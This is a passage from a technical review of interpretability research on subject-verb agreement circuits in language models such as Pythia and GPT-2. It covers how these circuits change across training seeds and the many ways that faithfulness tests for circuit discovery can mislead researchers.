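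The new route differs from the old one in more than location. The old route's heads read the subject's number almost entirely from the subject itself. L13H7 increasingly read it from the preposition as well, and the preposition's share of L13H7's sufficiency rose from 0.01 at step 8,000 to 0.18 at the end of training. L13H7 is also two layers earlier, so MLPs in layers 14 and 15 can process what it writes. Whether the two routes count as the same algorithm depends on how broadly one defines it. In both, a head copies number from earlier words to the last one, but the steps before and after differ.

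### Ten training runs of one model

The ten Pythia-410m models show which of these changes are typical. They have the same design, with 24 layers of 16 heads, and differ in the random choices made during training. Each percentage is again the lower of necessity and sufficiency.

| Seed | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, end | Main head, step 2,000 | Main head, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 12 | L22H11 (70%) | L22H11 (65%) |
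| 1 | 462 | 6 | L19H15 (90%) | L19H15 (81%) |
| 2 | 345 | 48 | L23H10 (49%) | L21H9 (34%) |
| 3 | 491 | 30 | L23H11 (56%) | L23H0 (53%) |
| 4 | 446 | 255 | L17H8 (94%) | L22H6 (71%) |
| 5 | 477 | 29 | L20H15 (80%) | L20H15 (88%) |
| 6 | 569 | 8 | L21H6 (42%) | L22H4 (56%) |
| 7 | 473 | 14 | L17H3 (69%) | L17H3 (51%) |
| 8 | 467 | 14 | L22H7 (85%) | L16H13 (49%) |
| 9 | 472 | 58 | L23H1 (59%) | L16H14 (32%) |

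Every model needed fewer neurons at the end of training than at step 2,000, although the final number ranged from 6 to 255. The decline wasn't always steady. Seed 9 needed 24 neurons at step 18,000 but 58 at the end.

The main head changed in six of the ten models and stayed the same in four. The new main head was in an earlier layer in three of the six, as in Pythia-1b, in a later layer in two, and in the same layer in one. The shift from L15H7 to L13H7 is therefore not a general rule. In all ten models, the main head ends up in the last third of the layers, on average 83% of the way through. L13H7 is at a similar depth in Pythia-1b.

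Seeds 3 and 4 had sudden jumps in their loss late in training, and their circuits expanded at the same points. Seed 3's circuit grew from 12 neurons at step 50,000 to 30 at the end, with none of the original 12 among them, but its agreement accuracy was not affected. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement and relearned it with a new and much larger set of neurons. Yao and colleagues think that training ended before this set could shrink.

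They don't know why the circuits become smaller. They hypothesise that a model first computes agreement using whatever features happen to be useful, and that this loose circuit then helps a more specialised one develop. To test this, researchers would have to interfere with the early circuit during training, as Chen and colleagues did with attention in BERT, and see whether the later one still develops.

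## Evidence on whether the tests can be trusted

Nearly every result on agreement circuits depends on replacing some of a model's activations and measuring the effect on the verb it predicts. Researchers have tested these measurements, mostly on tasks other than agreement, and found several ways a circuit can score well without being the mechanism the model uses, or without being the only one.

### Six choices behind every score

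Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) gave an early warning about these tests in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They identified six choices researchers make when measuring faithfulness.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features |
| What to replace | A part's whole output, a single edge, a path from input to output |
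| Replacement value | Zero, an average, random noise, the value on another sentence |
| Positions | All tokens or only certain ones |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one |
| Target | The circuit or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, including the one on the name circuit, and no two had made the same six choices.

Two reasonable ways to patch a model can test different things. Suppose an agreement circuit contains a transport head but only one of the edges that leave it. A researcher can run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and give the circuit's heads their outputs from "The keys to the cabinet". The plural signal then spreads along every edge that leaves those heads, including edges outside the circuit. Alternatively, the researcher can run the plural sentence and replace the value on every edge outside the circuit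 with its value from the singular sentence. The plural signal can then travel only along the circuit's own edges, so the circuit might fail this test even if it passed the first.

Miller and colleagues rescored published circuits for completing names, Python documentation and facts about athletes. Seemingly minor changes to the ablation often altered the scores considerably. They concluded that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

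"Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust" asks researchers to state exactly what they claim about a circuit, but does not recommend one correct ablation. It also introduced AutoCircuit, software that runs many versions of the test. The software makes scores easier to compare, but a researcher who gets 0.9 with one ablation and 0.5 with another still has to decide which test matches the claim.

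### Circuits from rare and common words

A search can also return a different circuit when only the vocabulary changes. Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences are meaningful, mainly on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to supply the target. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band in the models' training text, and a fifth mixed the bands. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

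The circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger.

But the edges that differed had similar effects on accuracy across bands. Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. In every model except the smallest, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

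In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found using words from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, while circuits found using the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even so, a researcher who searched using only common words would have found a circuit that did noticeably worse on rare ones.

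A repeat of the main experiments tested subject-verb agreement. Each prompt had six tokens, including a distractor whose number differed from the subject's, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". The circuits kept about 90–94% of the models' accuracy on average. The main comparison used nouns of matched length from three frequency bands.

| Model | Average edges per circuit | Overlap between bands | Overlap between searches in one band | Advantage on own band (points) |
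|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 99 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 133 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-1b | 151 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 386 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 1.1 |

The last column shows how much more accurate a circuit was on the band it came from than on the other two. Only Pythia-410m's advantage was statistically significant. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

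For agreement, two circuits found with nouns of different frequency differ about as much as two found with nouns of the same frequency. In Pythia-410m, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped more than circuits from the same band. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the search. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits from common nouns transferred better, which is the reverse of the copying result.

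### Could the comparison have found a real difference?

Comparisons that never detect a difference in function would produce the same results, so Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt told a small transformer either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten models they trained learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating the later attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating the later MLPs damaged only the memorised answers.

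In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. The overlap expected from their size alone was about 0.14. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that it might still miss competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a large model.

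Makou and colleagues list other limits. They tested one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation, mostly with one search algorithm, ACDC. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so if a model used the same edge at "to" for rare nouns and at "cabinet" for common ones, the two circuits would look identical. The experiments also can't detect differences between features inside one head. For agreement, they did not repeat the swaps of internal vectors or the check with a second search algorithm.

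### Several valid circuits for one behaviour

Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that can both complete the sentence about Mary and John, though they share only 4.1% of their edges. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed how common this can be in networks small enough to check every possibility. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. The team found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

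Makou and colleagues found signs of the same problem in language models. In Pythia-1.4b, three searches on copying with words from the same band found circuits that shared only 21–27% of their edges, yet the circuits worked equally well on each other's test data. They distinguish three possible causes: the search may be unstable, several subgraphs may be good enough to pass, or the model may have several independent routes. Their results support the first two explanations, but confirming the third would require ablating the alternative circuits separately and together.

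They recommend running a search at least three times, keeping the edges that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on every kind of input before concluding that two circuits work differently. Combining the runs raised accuracy on the copying task by about 5 percentage points. The procedure takes a lot of computing time, with the 75 copying circuits requiring about 736 GPU hours. It also identifies only what the search finds reliably. If a model has two routes for agreement and the algorithm nearly always keeps the same one, the procedure will miss the other.

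### Keeping connections that the search did not select

A test can overrate a circuit made of edges if it also keeps connections outside the circuit. Suppose a head carries the subject's number, and a search selects only the edge from that head to an MLP in the next layer. The head also sends its output to 50 other parts. An *edge-level* test keeps only the selected edge and replaces the values on the other 50 with those from the partner sentence. A *source-level* test keeps all 51 because they all start at a head in the circuit.

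Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on the copying task, using the edges that all five conditions shared. With these edges, Pythia-1.4b got about 12% of the answers right in the edge-level test. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same parts raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

The 85-point figure is an extreme case. The shared edges are only a fragment of each full circuit, so the source-level test filled in many missing connections. Makou and colleagues did not make this comparison for agreement. Still, the result shows that a source-level score can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and they say that most circuit studies test whole parts this way.

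Their remedy is to report edge-level scores and treat source-level scores as an upper limit. Edge-level scoring prevents unselected connections from contributing, but it also requires replacing many more of the signals that the circuit's parts normally receive.

### New samples, new phrasings and single sentences

Méloux and colleagues found that EAP-IG, the gradient method that did well on the MIB benchmark, can return a substantially different circuit when researchers draw new sentences from the same source. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) later examined why EAP-IG's circuits vary, using agreement as one of their three tasks.

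Wu and colleagues attribute some of this instability to the way EAP-IG averages gradients between the corrupted and clean inputs. Let aₖ be an activation after k of K equal steps and gₖ the gradient at that point. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while their own method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step:

EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

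CEAP score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1.8 in one step and from 1.8 to 2 in the next. The model's score rises by the same amount as the activation up to 1.8 and then stays flat, so the gradients are 1 and 0. EAP-IG estimates the effect as 2 × (1 + 0)/2 = 1. CEAP gives 1 × 1.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is the true change in the score.

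To compare CEAP with EAP-IG, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 sentence pairs for each task and searched for a circuit using each sample separately. The CEAP circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits and were about equally faithful. CEAP therefore reduces the variation between samples but doesn't eliminate it.

The circuit found for a task can depend on how the task is phrased. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They concluded that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the same task in countless ways.

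That conclusion goes further than the overlaps can support, since Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with different edges can do the same job. The difference did matter in one case described by Wu and colleagues. When they patched a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence into another sentence, the model favoured singular verbs instead. Yao and colleagues' circuit in Pythia-1b did work across prepositional phrases and relative clauses, but it mostly failed after an added adverb. How far a circuit generalises seems to depend on the model and on which phrasings are compared, so researchers have to test it on each new phrasing.

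Wu and colleagues also tried models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most weights at zero, in the hope that sparsity would force different phrasings to share a circuit. These models were built for code, so the tasks involved quotation marks and the choice between "else" and "elif". As the models became sparser, circuits for different phrasings of one task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for every task.

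A circuit that is faithful on average can also have a terrible score on a single sentence. Wu and colleagues argue that this is usually harmless and comes from dividing by a small number. Their score is

unfaithfulness = |circuit's effect − model's effect| / |model's effect|

where the effect is how far the preference for one verb form shifts when the subject's number changes. If the model's preference shifts by 0.8 and the circuit is off by 0.08, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the model's preference shifts by only 0.002 and the circuit is off by 0.02, unfaithfulness is 10, although the circuit's error is four times smaller. In their data, the worst scores generally came from sentences where the model's own effect was close to zero. Reporting the error before division makes such cases easy to recognise.

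### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so even an imperfect score is useful if it ranks them correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size for the same task. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts from how closely its probabilities matched the model's, and measured its behaviour on 100 new prompts, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the model. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

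Four of the tasks used language models with circuits that people had already studied. The model had to fill in a name, a later year, an acronym or a piece of Python documentation. None of them is an agreement task. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same search method, and the average loss in performance on the misranked pairs.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
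|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, the most common ablation in such searches, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one in 13.2–24.4% of pairs. A wrong choice made a small difference, one or two percentage points on average. Mean and zero ablation did worse in every row of the results, but the comparison favours resampling because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure behaviour on the new prompts.

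Some misranking is expected because faithfulness and the behavioural test measure different things. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 52% and "is" 48%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, so its probabilities are very close to the model's but its answer is wrong. Another gives 80% and 20%, which is much further off but produces the right answer. The first circuit ranks higher on faithfulness and the second ranks higher on the behavioural test, and neither ranking is obviously wrong.

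Geng and colleagues identified a further cause, which is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs that the circuit's own parts receive. A circuit may then score well because it works well on these unusual inputs, even though it reproduces the model's behaviour less well. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked, half from language models and half from artificial models. They restored the model's normal signals on some of the connections outside both circuits and scored each pair again. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

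The result supports their explanation for these pairs, but they selected the cases and allowed up to 50 attempts on each. The same procedure might also overturn some correct rankings. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restoration is not a remedy, because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it could not compute itself. Changing the formula for the score doesn't solve the problem either, since faithfulness based on logit differences and faithfulness based on probability differences misranked pairs about equally often on the language-model tasks. For now, the safest approach is to compare circuits on new prompts and with more than one ablation before choosing between them.

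### Models with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so when a proposed circuit scores low, either the circuit or the test could be wrong. Researchers can check the test on models whose mechanism they know. InterpBench is a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers in which specified parts carry out a specified computation. If the known circuit fails a test or scores lower than a damaged copy, the test is wrong.

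Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench tasks and made damaged copies of each known circuit by swapping some of its edges for others, keeping the size the same. In one task, the copy scored higher than the original in 71.7% of comparisons with zero ablation, although these copies reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With resampling, the copy scored higher in 1.1% of comparisons, and those copies were almost as good as the original.

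InterpBench also shows that an edge-level test can reject a correct circuit if the list of its edges is incomplete. The benchmark's known circuits consist of whole parts, and a list of the edges between those parts leaves out some of the information they pass on. In one task, Geng and colleagues had to expand the list from 30 edges to 587 before the circuit computed what it was supposed to.

Models like these are much simpler than language models, so a test that works on them may fail elsewhere. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by search methods, resampling misranked 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench but 18.0% in the language models. Results from InterpBench alone would therefore have overstated how reliable resampling was on the language models.

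The alternative is to compare a new circuit with one that people have described in a real model. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) did this for agreement in GPT-2 small. Khadka trained a program to remove edges step by step on other tasks, then used it to find an agreement circuit. The circuit had 480 edges and included 11 of the 12 heads that Africa had identified for verb conjugation. Khadka's other checks are more informative than this overlap, because those 12 heads may not be an agreement circuit and 480 edges could touch many of the model's heads. Removing the circuit destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size were not faithful.

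### Backup parts

Backup parts, like those in the name circuit, can hide the effect of an ablation. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds 2.5 only when A is ablated. Ablating A then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5.

| Intervention | Fall in the logit difference |
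|---|---|
| Ablate A and let B respond | 0.5 |
| Ablate B | 0 |
| Ablate A and B together | 3 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its normal output | 3 |

Testing the heads separately does not reveal that they carry a signal worth 3. The last two rows show possible remedies, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues combined in JuntaLearner. The method draws random sets of heads, patches each set as a group, and learns which heads belong in the most effective sets. It begins with large sets, which are more likely to include both a head and its backup, and gradually makes them smaller. It can also hold some later heads at their normal outputs.

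Starting the search with large sets of heads gave better results than testing single heads throughout. Holding all the later heads fixed made the overall results worse in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, even though it had put the name movers back above their backups in GPT-2 small. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved one measure and worsened two.

Interactions between heads matter a lot in some circuits, but on average JuntaLearner did only slightly better than patching each head separately. Its clearest advantage was speed on Llama, the largest model, where the search took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

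The same study exposed a weakness in tests of necessity. A circuit may seem necessary for agreement because ablating it damages something the model needs for many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtracted the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. In Qwen, EAP-IG's top-ranked heads were among the most damaging to ablate for four of the five tasks. But for three tasks the corrected score was negative, meaning that ablating the heads hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the target task. The corrected score also depends on which other tasks are chosen. If the model uses the same heads for agreement and pronouns, including pronouns among the other tasks would lower the agreement circuit's score, even though the model does use those heads for agreement.

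### Swaps that activate an unused direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues explained how swapping a single direction can change a prediction even if the model never uses that direction. Suppose a part's vector has two entries. The first is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, but no later part uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but a later part would favour "are" if that entry were 1. Neither entry therefore helps the model make the verb agree with its subject.

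Now suppose a researcher swaps the direction halfway between them, a = (0.71, 0.71). The base sentence has the vector (−1, 0) and the source sentence (1, 0). Their components along a are −0.71 and +0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 × a to the base vector:

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, so the model favours "are". The swap has activated a connection that ordinary sentences never use, but the researcher might conclude that the direction carries grammatical number. Distributed alignment search (DAS) could easily choose this direction because changing it strongly affects the verb.

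A researcher can check for this by swapping the whole vector. In the example, this gives (1, 0). The second entry stays at 0 and the verb doesn't change, so the single direction's effect must have been artificial. Yao and colleagues' transport head in Pythia-1b passes this check. Failing it is less conclusive, because the rest of the vector might contain a real signal that pushes the other way. The researcher can then look at the parts of the direction separately to see whether the part that later layers read also differs between singular and plural sentences.

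### Matching any algorithm to any network

The result of an interchange intervention depends on how the researcher matches the algorithm's variables to the network. DAS matches them to directions in the network's activations, but the general definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated matches. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, without restrictions on the match, researchers can make almost any algorithm fit.

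To see why, suppose that a layer's vector is different for every sentence. A sufficiently complicated function could then identify the sentence from the vector, like a lookup table. Take "The key to the cabinet" as the base sentence and "The guard's keys to the cabinet" as the source. If the hypothesis is that the network tracks the subject, the verb after the swap should be "are", so the function can look up both sentences and insert a vector that produces "are". If the hypothesis is that the network tracks the first noun, the verb should be "is", and the function can insert a vector that produces "is". Both hypotheses would score 100%, because the function determines the verb and the network only has to produce it from the inserted vector.

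One remedy is to allow only simple matches, such as matching the variable to a single direction. One direction can't hold a lookup table for thousands of sentences, so a high score is harder to get by accident. But if the model represented grammatical number in a more complicated way, the correct hypothesis would fail the test.

Simple matches can also be found in a model that has learned nothing, as when DAS had effects in an untrained model. Researchers can guard against this by running the same search on an untrained model and by testing the direction found in the trained model on new vocabulary and sentence structures, as Kumon and Yanaka did for filler-gap sentences.
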